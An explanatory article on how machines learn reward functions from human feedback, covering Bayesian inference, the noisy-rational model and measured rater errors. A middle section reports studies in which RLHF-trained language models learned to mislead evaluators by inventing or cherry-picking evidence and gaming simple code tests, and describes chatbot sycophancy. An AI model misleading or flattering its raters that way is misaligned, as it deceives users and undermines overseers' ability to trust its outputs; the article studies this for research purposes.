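# How far to trust human feedback when a machine learns a reward function

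## How does a machine learn a reward function from people?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from what they do, say or choose, and uses the result to guide its own behaviour. The system learns a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for what people want more. Researchers first developed the approach for robots and game-playing programs, and since about 2019 they have also used it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Feedback is anything a person does that the system uses to learn the reward, from a full demonstration of a task to a press of the off button.

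Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program improves by trial and error, repeating whatever earns a high number from a reward function. Sometimes a designer can write this function by hand. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. That rule fits on one line and leaves out little that anybody cares about.

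A household robot carries dishes from the dining table to the kitchen, and a pale rug lies across the shortest path. A designer might award one point for each dish that reaches the sink. That rule gives the robot no reason to avoid the rug, so it will cross with wet wheels if crossing saves a second. The designer can add a penalty for touching the rug, but the robot must also avoid disturbing the sleeping dog and the guest who is still eating, and the list has no obvious end. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* about a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The designer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple definition often produces behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy people. Yet the rug's owner can tell a good trip from a bad one at a glance, and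 reward learning tries to use that judgement.

A state is the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, what it carries and where the rug lies. An action is something the robot can do next, such as rolling forward or turning. A policy is the rule that picks actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability in each state. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, such as one whole trip to the kitchen. The reward function scores the steps of a trajectory, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total score, often counting later rewards somewhat less than early ones.

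*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses a small version of this scene, a grid with a rug in it. The reward function consists of three numerical weights: one for staying off the rug, one for not getting it dirty and one for reaching the goal. Learning the reward function means finding these weights.

### The kinds of feedback

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) call feedback instructive when a person uses it to tell the robot what to do. In a demonstration, the owner performs the task, perhaps by guiding the robot to the kitchen by hand. In a correction, the owner changes what the robot is already doing, for example by nudging it away from the rug mid-trip. In an order, the owner states what they want in words, such as "avoid the rug".

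Other feedback is evaluative, which means the owner judges how well the robot is doing. In a comparison, the owner watches two trips and picks the better one. To give a rating, the owner scores a single trip, say from one to five. A stop signal ends a trip early, which marks the behaviour as unacceptable but doesn't show what the robot should have done instead.

Each kind of feedback leaves different gaps in what the machine learns about the reward. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards on a ten-by-ten grid from two demonstrations, from 256 comparisons or from 128 ratings. The demonstrations determined the reward along the demonstrated routes but left it undetermined in large parts of the grid. Comparisons gave information about more of the grid, but sometimes led to high reward for places that many trips only passed through. Ratings identified the goal but gave little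 information about its surroundings. Stop signals, which were also tested, identified the bad regions but gave hardly any guidance on where to go instead. Combining all four kinds recovered the true reward much more closely. The feedback was simulated and did not come from people, so these results show how much each kind of feedback can reveal about the reward when it follows the assumed pattern.

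### Bayes' rule and the human model

A trip around the rug is not itself a reward function, and the system needs some way to get from one to the other. The most explicit way is Bayes' rule, which Ramachandran and Amir (2007) applied to demonstrations in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The designer starts with a prior, which states how plausible each candidate reward function is before any feedback arrives. The likelihood states how probable the observed feedback would be if a given candidate were the true one. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that everything adds up to one, gives the posterior: the system's belief about the reward function after taking the feedback into account. In one line,

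$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(D \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

where $R$ is a candidate reward function, $D$ is the feedback, and the sum runs over all the candidates. If several pieces of feedback are independent of one another once the reward is fixed, their likelihoods multiply, so a demonstration, a rating and a stop signal can all feed the same posterior.

Suppose there are two candidate reward functions. Under one, the rug matters enough to justify a detour. Under the other, it does not matter, and the short path across it is better. The prior probability of each is 0.5. The robot shows the owner both paths, and the owner picks the detour. If the designer assumes that people pick the better path nine times out of ten, the likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.1, and the posterior probability that the rug matters is 0.9. If the designer assumes that people never make mistakes, the posterior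 is 1. If the designer assumes that the owner answered without looking at the screen, both likelihoods are 0.5 and the posterior stays at 0.5.

The owner gave the same answer each time, but $P(D \mid R)$ changed. That term is a claim about what a person would do, given what they want. This claim is the system's human model. Lindner and El-Assady point out that all of these methods need a human model, and that the usual choice is to assume people are perfectly rational or at least unbiased.

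The human model is easy to overlook because many methods never write it down. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, survey algorithms that interpret "good" and "bad" button presses differently. Some take a press as the reward for the step just completed. TAMER takes it as a score for how well things should go from here if the robot behaved ideally afterwards. COACH takes it as a measure of improvement over what the robot usually does, so an owner who cheers the first clean detour and then goes quiet has not changed their mind, because the detour is no longer an improvement. Zhang and colleagues report that whether these algorithms converge depends critically on whether the trainer's actual feedback matches the assumed kind. Silence needs interpreting too. In one experiment they describe, the researchers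 told some trainers that silence would count as approval and others that it would count as disapproval, and the learner had to interpret silence accordingly to do well.

Learning from stop signals and orders also relies on an implicit model of the person. Jeon and colleagues treat each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which the person may never have seen listed. Someone who switches the robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that they preferred it to stand still from that moment on rather than finish the planned trip. Similarly, an owner who says "avoid the rug" chose that order over every other order they might have given. A robot could obey by never leaving the dining room, but an owner who wanted that would more likely have said "stay where you are". Both interpretations depend on assumptions about the person. For example, leaving the robot running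 is a choice only if the owner was watching.

Behaviour alone does not contain enough information for a machine to learn both what a person wants and how they plan. Someone who walks around a rug may want it clean and plan well, or may want it dirty and plan terribly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that many such pairs of a reward function and a way of planning explain the same actions, and that favouring the simplest pair does not in general recover the true preferences. The machine therefore needs information from outside the data, which in practice comes from the designer's assumptions.

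### Inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF

Two research traditions have developed from these ideas. The older is inverse reinforcement learning, which *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which derives behaviour from a reward function. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell intended it both for modelling how people and animals learn and for supplying a reward function to build a capable agent.

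Learning a reward function from demonstrations differs from behavioural cloning, in which a robot learns to copy the owner's movements without learning their purpose. When a robot only copies, small deviations carry it into situations that the demonstrations never covered, and its errors pile up. A learned reward function still applies when somebody moves the rug. But learning one takes a lot of computation, because most versions of the method solve a whole reinforcement learning problem every time they revise the estimated reward. The method also needs somebody who can demonstrate the task, which is an obstacle if the machine has, say, many joints and a body unlike a human one.

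In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a machine's behaviour rather than demonstrate the task themselves, as they do in inverse reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to predict the answers. This is a reward model, a network trained on human feedback to predict reward and then used to train another model. Here, it trained the policy that played the game or controlled the robot, while people continued to compare new clips. People judged less than one per cent of what the system did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had an obvious formula for the reward.

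Language models follow the same plan, in three steps that Lambert sets out. Developers first train the model on example questions and answers so that it responds to requests. Next they collect comparisons between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The prompt is treated as the state and the complete answer as a single action, so most of the methods for handling long trajectories are unnecessary. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this recipe, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. Developers now combine RLHF with other training stages, including reinforcement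 learning on mathematics and programming tasks where a program can check the answer.

Lambert notes that researchers often treat the two traditions as separate subjects because the engineering has so little in common. The statistics are more alike. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) treat both an expert's written answer and a rater's preference label as human choices. They analyse both with discrete choice models, which earlier researchers had used to study, for instance, how people choose a means of transport. Both traditions therefore need a model of how people choose. This model is unusually visible in the system built by Christiano and colleagues, who assumed that people choose better clips more often. They also added a flat ten per cent chance that any answer was random, reasoning that people sometimes err even when the right answer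 is plain.

### One best guess or a range of beliefs

The posterior in Bayes' rule covers every candidate reward function, but most working systems keep only the one that makes the observed feedback most probable. This procedure, called maximum likelihood, produces a point estimate. The reward models in Lambert's recipe are point estimates.

The difference between a point estimate and a full posterior shows up where there is little feedback. Suppose the owner has only compared trips that ended in the kitchen. Those comparisons give information about how much the rug matters, but not about how much reaching the kitchen matters. A point estimate still includes a value for reaching the kitchen, with nothing to mark it as a guess. A full posterior stays as spread out over that value as the prior was, and a designer can use the spread to decide what to ask next or when the robot should hold back.

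Full posteriors take a lot of computation because the sum in the denominator runs over all possible reward functions, and for realistic problems nobody can compute it exactly. On small grids, Baur and colleagues needed about 155 seconds for a standard sampling method and under five for their own approximation. On harder control tasks, the sampling method was impractical. As a rougher substitute, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different resamplings of the same comparisons and took disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. They used it to pick the next clips to show, but on some tasks this made the results worse.

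A designer decides how much of the machine's uncertainty about the reward function to keep, and separately whether to treat human feedback as correct or as fallible evidence. A standard reward model keeps only a point estimate, or single best guess, but its likelihood still allows for a rater occasionally preferring the worse answer.

Full trust means treating the feedback as correct. The most direct way to do this is to use the feedback itself as the reward. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that counted approval as +0.5, disapproval as −0.5 and silence as zero. It learned useful policies from consistent trainers and worse ones from inconsistent trainers. Full trust can also mean assuming that the person never picks the worse option. Jeon and colleagues show that each choice then becomes a hard constraint, which eliminates every reward function that scores the chosen path below a rejected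 one. A single careless answer can therefore permanently eliminate the true reward function.

Alternatively, the machine can treat feedback as evidence from a person who usually but not always chooses well. In the most common version, the noisy-rational model, the probability that the person chooses an option grows exponentially with its reward. A careless answer moves the posterior in the wrong direction, but later answers can move it back. However, the designer has to specify how people err, and may get this wrong. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a mistaken model of people could learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

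## How often is human feedback wrong, and in what ways?

A model of how people give feedback includes an assumption about how often they err. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed that one answer in ten was random. Researchers can test such assumptions by asking two people the same question, or by asking one person the same question twice. When the right answer is already known, they can also check how often raters give it.

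### How often raters agree

Two people who compare the same pair of answers typically pick the same one 60 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they chose at random. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, found nearly 80 per cent agreement among human annotators on 300 pairs, above the usual range of 60 to 75. Experts who take their time still disagree. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, experts in the relevant occupation compared finished work without knowing who or what had produced it. They spent over an hour on each comparison on average and agreed only 71 per cent of the time.

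Raters evidently agree much more often on whether a figure is right than on which report is better. *MKA* (2026) also tests AI on professional tasks, but its raters checked each piece of work against narrow factual criteria, such as whether a computed value fell within a set tolerance. Pairs of raters gave the same verdict 99.8 per cent of the time.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68 per cent). The rate was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the noisy-rational model, in which people make more mistakes when the options are closer in reward.

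### Why agreement is not accuracy

If two raters each pick the better answer 82 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 70 per cent of comparisons (0.82² + 0.18²), including a few where both are wrong. Inferring 82 per cent accuracy from 70 per cent agreement works only if the errors are independent. Two raters who always choose the longer answer will agree every time, even when the longer answer is worse. Frequent disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either rater is making mistakes, because they may want different things from a chatbot.

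In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to judge, using online research, whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Their judgements matched labels from high-quality raters 75.1 per cent of the time. Those labels also came from people and may contain errors, and the researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

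These figures combine five kinds of failure: random slips, systematic bias, ignorance, being misled by the system under evaluation, and differences in values that only look like errors.

### Random slips

A rater may misread an answer, click the wrong button or give a score without having any real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. One annotator saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that just repeated the prompt. In 20 per cent of 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. For the median annotator the rate was 56 per cent. The two figures differ because the pooled rate gives more weight to annotators with many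 repeated items.

Slips cancel out over many answers if they are equally likely in either direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found signs that some inconsistency is biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset where people score how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the annotators gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The consistent annotators weren't necessarily right, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will also look consistent, but a designer can't assume that inconsistencies cancel out.

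### Systematic bias: length, confidence and flattery

Raters tend to prefer longer answers. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), a difference in length changed an answer's win rate by 21.4 per cent on a set of research questions. The strength of this preference varies between groups of raters. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where users compare answers about scientific literature, reports a length coefficient of 0.141 in its model of users' votes. The coefficient is 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, a general site for comparing two models' answers, and 0.33 for Search Arena, which covers models that search the web. Some of this preference may be reasonable, because a longer answer can contain more of what the user needed.

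Bias is clearer in how people judge citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), users rewarded citations that were irrelevant to the claim almost as strongly as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). But users of *SciArena* preferred correctly attributed citations, and the human judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* preferred fewer citations and penalised mismatched ones. A bias measured in one group of raters may therefore be weak or absent in another.

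*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some answers, the model was told to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure, and raters never saw this instruction. One group of paid online workers marked the errors in each answer, using a form that asked them to look facts up. A second group rated overall quality, and a third rated assertiveness. The study collected 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Excluding refusals, the shares of answers with a factual error were as follows:

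| Style of answer | Crowdworkers' count | Researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, even though the researchers found more errors there than in any other style. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, yet crowdworkers reported more errors in them than in ordinary ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style and were testing their own hypothesis, so the exact differences between styles are uncertain. However, the crowdworkers' overall undercount is much too large to be explained by the small sample. Perceived assertiveness also correlated with perceived quality (0.68), though this could partly be because good answers sound more assured.

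More recent work has concentrated on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter users. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for its origins in three datasets of human choices, using an AI grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, a crowdworker dataset from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable answer 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries.

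Users are often right, so much of that margin isn't bias. On valid factual claims, it was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The worrying cases are users' invalid claims about morality or personal conflicts, where the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

Experiments comparing assistants also find that people prefer agreement, up to a point. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6 per cent chose to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most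 useful advice. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that ratings rose from critical to mildly affirming answers, then fell when flattery became excessive.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary assistant with two versions told to flatter and one told to put accuracy first. When a simulated user kept disputing its answers, the accuracy-first version scored 81.9 per cent on a test of truthfulness, compared with 59.6 for the ordinary one and 8.7 for the most flattering one. But in two studies with 398 people, participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the rest. The flattering versions did no better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users much of the time. People seem to penalise an assistant for contradicting them more than they reward extra flattery.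 A participant who felt disrespected may have reported that feeling correctly, but a developer would be wrong to read the rating as a judgement of accuracy.

### Answers the rater cannot check

Raters often lack the time or knowledge to tell whether an answer is right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 experienced readers to judge a model's answers to two-option questions about long passages. The model argued for the option it chose, and the readers had three minutes to judge each answer using a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Even before any RLHF, the readers misjudged 41 to 43 per cent of the answers, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each computer program and could run their own tests, misjudged 31 per cent of the programs.

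These evaluators earned more for correct judgements, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for their errors. The answer key for the reading questions came from people who had no time limit, so the task was within human ability, but three minutes was too short.

### Raters misled by the system under evaluation

Wen and colleagues tested how these error rates change when RLHF trains a model to win approval. For the reading task, they trained one version with a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked code. Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The last column of the table covers questions the model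 got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. On the reading task, the trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

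In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original experiment's code and argue that ordinary RLHF would not have produced its result. The software cut the passages so short that, for roughly 87 per cent of the reading questions, the model in training could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never received the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas the original experiment had shown no gain.

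The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in working out the truth. Their rerun covered one of the three settings and involved no human evaluators, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands, but it no longer supports the claim that standard training has this effect. The original experiment shows how easily a model can mislead people when it learns to sound right without being able to be right. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger, which has appeared in products trained on users' ratings, such as the 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users.

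An AI assistant meant to help raters can also mislead them. Jain and colleagues gave some participants an AI fact-checking assistant, and those who saw its verdicts, confidence and explanations relied on it too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong, but the benefit disappeared as raters gained practice.

### Differences in values that look like error

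Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, contrast two comparisons. In the first, a user asks for a 10 a.m. appointment and one reply moves it to 2 p.m., so nearly every rater should choose the other. In the second, one reply offers practical help and the other offers empathy and reassurance. Pan and colleagues suppose that the true preference is for practical help, which makes a vote for reassurance noise. But they also say that neither quality is always more important, and a rater who wanted comfort has not misread anything.

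Instructions can produce the same effect. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can be consistent, so asking either one the same question twice won't reveal the difference.

### Which errors shrink with more answers

If five raters are each right 75 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. Jain and colleagues took the majority of about 5.5 ratings per sentence, and accuracy rose only from 75.1 to 80.6 per cent, so their raters must have tended to make mistakes on the same sentences. On a sentence where each rater has a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of five is right only 32 per cent of the time, so voting lowers accuracy.

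Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, recall a famous example from psychology. People read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Most judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Asking more people wouldn't correct the error, since most of them would make it too.

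A reward model pools answers across many comparisons, so it averages out random errors but learns shared ones. Careless clicks mostly mean that the model needs more data. If raters share a preference for confident answers, more data teaches the model that preference more exactly. Ignorance can cause either kind of error. When raters who can't check an answer guess at random, their votes cancel out and the few who know decide the result, but if they all rely on the same cue, such as length, the error stays.

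Errors caused by misleading answers can grow during training, because training changes the answers that people judge. Giving raters more time or better evidence would address the cause, while additional raters with the same three minutes would be open to the same arguments.

When people disagree because their values differ, collecting more answers gives a better estimate of how many hold each view, as long as the pool includes those people. Reducing the answers to a majority label discards that estimate. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. Those groups would still be outvoted in a larger sample from the same pool.

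## What changes when feedback is treated as evidence and not as truth?

People often disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices. A system can still take each answer at face value, either by using the feedback as the reward itself or by assuming that the person always picks the best option.

### Feedback as the reward itself

A designer can use a person's scores directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. The robot then looks for the behaviour that earns the most praise. Suppose the owner of the dish-carrying robot presses "good", worth one point, whenever it moves closer to the sink, and presses nothing when it moves away. A robot that keeps rolling forward and back earns a point every two steps indefinitely, while a robot that delivers the dishes stops earning points when it arrives. Researchers call this kind of loop a positive reward cycle. *Interactive Learning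 from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which such cycles often led to unintended behaviour.

The owner in this example pressed the button sensibly every time, but the robot added up as reward what the owner meant as comments. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's scores behave like a fixed reward. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones, and to score each step from −50 to 50. They told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. Workers whose dog had been bad gave its first step a median score of +24. The median for the same step was −23.5 when the dog had been alright and −18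 when it had been good.

A fixed reward function would give that step the same number every time. These workers apparently scored the dog against what they had come to expect of it, so even a perfectly attentive trainer's scores would mislead a system that added them up.

### Feedback as the choice of a perfect optimiser

The other form of full trust assumes that the person knows what they want and never picks a worse option. Inverse reinforcement learning started from this assumption: *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises the set of all reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. More generally, if a person picks $c^*$ from a set of options $C$, the reward function $r$ has to satisfy

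$$r(c^*) \ge r(c) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C$$

and the system discards every reward function that doesn't. When the reward function is a handful of weights, as in the rug example, each comparison cuts the space of possible weights in two and throws one side away.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how wide a range of reward functions different kinds of feedback leave open under this reading. With five pieces of feedback of one kind, demonstrations left the narrowest range, because a single demonstration counts as better than every alternative route. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the narrowest range, because they can be made between any two routes.

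Treating feedback as truth is an efficient way to learn from somebody who never errs. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that a robot can do no better than follow every order from such a person. With anybody else, the method quickly fails. If the owner picks the detour on Monday and the short path on Tuesday, only reward functions that score the two paths equally fit both choices. The system would conclude that the owner doesn't care about the rug, even if they had picked the detour 999 times and the short path once.

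### The noisy-rational model

The usual alternative, the noisy-rational model, keeps the idea that people choose for the sake of reward but lets them miss. Its formula is

$$P(c^* \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c^*))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c))}$$

The numerator is the weight of the chosen option, and the denominator adds up the weights of all the options so that the probabilities sum to one. The rationality level β sets how strongly reward affects the choice. With two options, the formula depends only on the gap between their rewards:

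$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r_1 - r_2))}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things from pairwise comparisons. With β = 1, a person is equally likely to pick either option when the gap is zero, and picks the better one 73 per cent of the time when the gap is one, 88 per cent when it is two and 99.3 per cent when it is five. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

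Only the gaps between rewards affect the model's predictions, so adding ten points to every option leaves them unchanged. Doubling every reward while halving β also leaves them unchanged, because β multiplies the reward. A reward gap of one unit therefore has no meaning until somebody fixes β.

At β = 0 every option has the same weight and the person chooses at random, so the feedback carries no information. As β grows, the best option takes a larger share of the probability, and in the limit the person always picks it. A reward function that ranks another option above the observed choice then has zero likelihood, which is the same constraint as in the previous section. The perfect optimiser is therefore a special case of the noisy-rational model, with β at infinity. Using feedback as the reward itself involves no model of how the person chooses, so it is not a special case of the noisy-rational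 model.

The direction of β differs between papers. Milli and colleagues divide by β in $\exp(Q/\beta)$, where $Q$ is the value of an order. The person in their model therefore becomes rational as β approaches zero and random as it approaches infinity, although they too call β the rationality parameter. Their standard setting of β = 2 corresponds to 0.5 in the formulas above. Other papers use the same direction as those formulas but change the letter or the name. For example, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) write α and call it an inverse temperature in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*.

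### Why an exponential?

Many other formulas would also make better options more likely. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential by starting from a person who chooses well enough but not perfectly, which the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Suppose a designer knows only the person's average reward, which falls short of the best possible by ε. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the designer should assume the most spread-out pattern of choices that produces this average, because any other pattern would assume something about the person that the designer has no grounds for.

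In symbols, the designer looks for probabilities $p(c)$ that maximise the entropy $-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$, subject to two conditions: the probabilities sum to one, and the expected reward $\sum_c p(c)\,r(c)$ equals the best reward minus ε. Attaching a multiplier β to the reward condition and λ to the other, and setting the derivative for each $p(c)$ to zero, gives

$$-\log p(c) - 1 + \beta\, r(c) + \lambda = 0$$

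which rearranges to $p(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, r(c))$. So β enters as the multiplier on the person's expected reward, and each shortfall ε corresponds to exactly one β. The smaller the shortfall, the larger the β.

For example, suppose an owner chooses among three trips worth 2, 1 and 0, and the choices average 1.5. The owner might pick the best trip three times in four and the worst trip once in four, or split the choices evenly between the best and the middle trip. Both patterns give that average, but each assumes that the owner never picks one of the trips. The maximum-entropy distribution gives the trips probabilities of 62, 27 and 12 per cent, from best to worst (β is about 0.83), so every trip remains possible but worse ones are less likely.

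The same formula can be derived in other ways. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions a derivation in which people must use energy to find out which option is best and stop before they are certain. The entropy argument, though, is a rule about what to assume in ignorance, not a finding about people. An owner who actually alternates between the best trip and the worst has the same average reward as the owner in the formula, but a designer who has seen this pattern has no reason to keep using the exponential.

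### One formula for many kinds of feedback

The formula needs a set of options and a reward for each. In a comparison, both are clear. For other kinds of feedback, Jeon and colleagues supply them through an approach they call reward-rational choice. The designer first decides what else the person could have done, then translates each option into a trip that the reward function can score.

| Feedback | What the person could have done | The trip that each option stands for |
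|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pick either trip | The trip itself |
| Demonstration | Make any possible trip | The trip itself |
| Stop signal | Press the button or leave it | Pressed: the trip so far, then standing still. Left alone: the whole planned trip |
| Correction | Push the robot in any direction | The planned trip, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Praise or scolding | Say "good" or "bad" | "Good": the trip the robot made. "Bad": the trip the person expected |

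A press of the stop button then has the same likelihood as a comparison:

$$P(\text{stop} \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\text{halted}))}{\exp(\beta\, r(\text{halted})) + \exp(\beta\, r(\text{planned}))}$$

Suppose standing still is worth 0, and the robot is unsure whether its planned trip across the rug is worth −3 or +2. With β = 1, an owner would press the button 95 per cent of the time if the trip is worth −3, and 12 per cent of the time, by mistake, if it is worth +2. One press therefore favours −3 by about eight to one. That is strong evidence, but it doesn't rule out +2, because the press could have been a mistake.

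The sum in the denominator for a demonstration runs over every trip the owner could have made. If the robot has four possible moves at each of twenty steps, there are about a trillion trips. Larian and colleagues avoid the sum by treating a demonstration as a series of choices, one per step, in which the person tends to pick moves that leave more reward within reach.

The last row of the table explains the feedback given to the virtual dogs. If "good" means "better than I expected", the same step earns praise from someone who expected a bad dog but not from someone who expected a good one. Jeon and colleagues also apply the scheme to reward functions that designers write by hand. A designer who tested a robot in an empty dining room may have written a reward that doesn't mention guests. Taken literally, that reward sets no penalty for bumping into them. If the robot instead treats it as one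 choice among rewards that would all have worked in the empty room, the right penalty remains unknown.

Each kind of feedback can have its own β, but setting these values is a problem in itself. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) find that overestimating people's rationality can do serious damage (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*).

A designer can also be wrong about which options the person had. If a chair blocked the owner's way on the short path, the detour was the only route, and their demonstration is no evidence about the rug. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk whenever the person isn't shown the set of options.

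A rater may also be judging something other than the reward in the exponent. Dandekar and colleagues describe a rater who compares two drives, one along a cliff edge and one on a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly and much worse for one that doesn't. Standard reward models assume that the rater adds up the reward within each clip. Another model assumes that the rater judges how good each action is for a driver who acts perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues propose a third, which uses whatever level of skill the rater expects. In their study with people, changing what raters believed about the system's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. A designer who assumes the wrong model will misread even careful answers, and adjusting β won't correct the error.

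### Ten answers, one of them different

Suppose a system considers only two hypotheses, which start out equally likely. Under one, option 1 is better than option 2 by one unit of reward, and under the other it is worse by one unit. A person compares the two options ten times and picks option 1 nine times.

One form of full trust assumes that people always choose the better option. Under that assumption, a learner can't make sense of nine answers for option 1 and one for option 2. The single answer for option 2 has zero probability if option 1 is better, and the other nine have zero probability if option 1 is worse. Applying Bayes' rule then means dividing zero by zero, so the learner can't calculate which option is more likely to be better.

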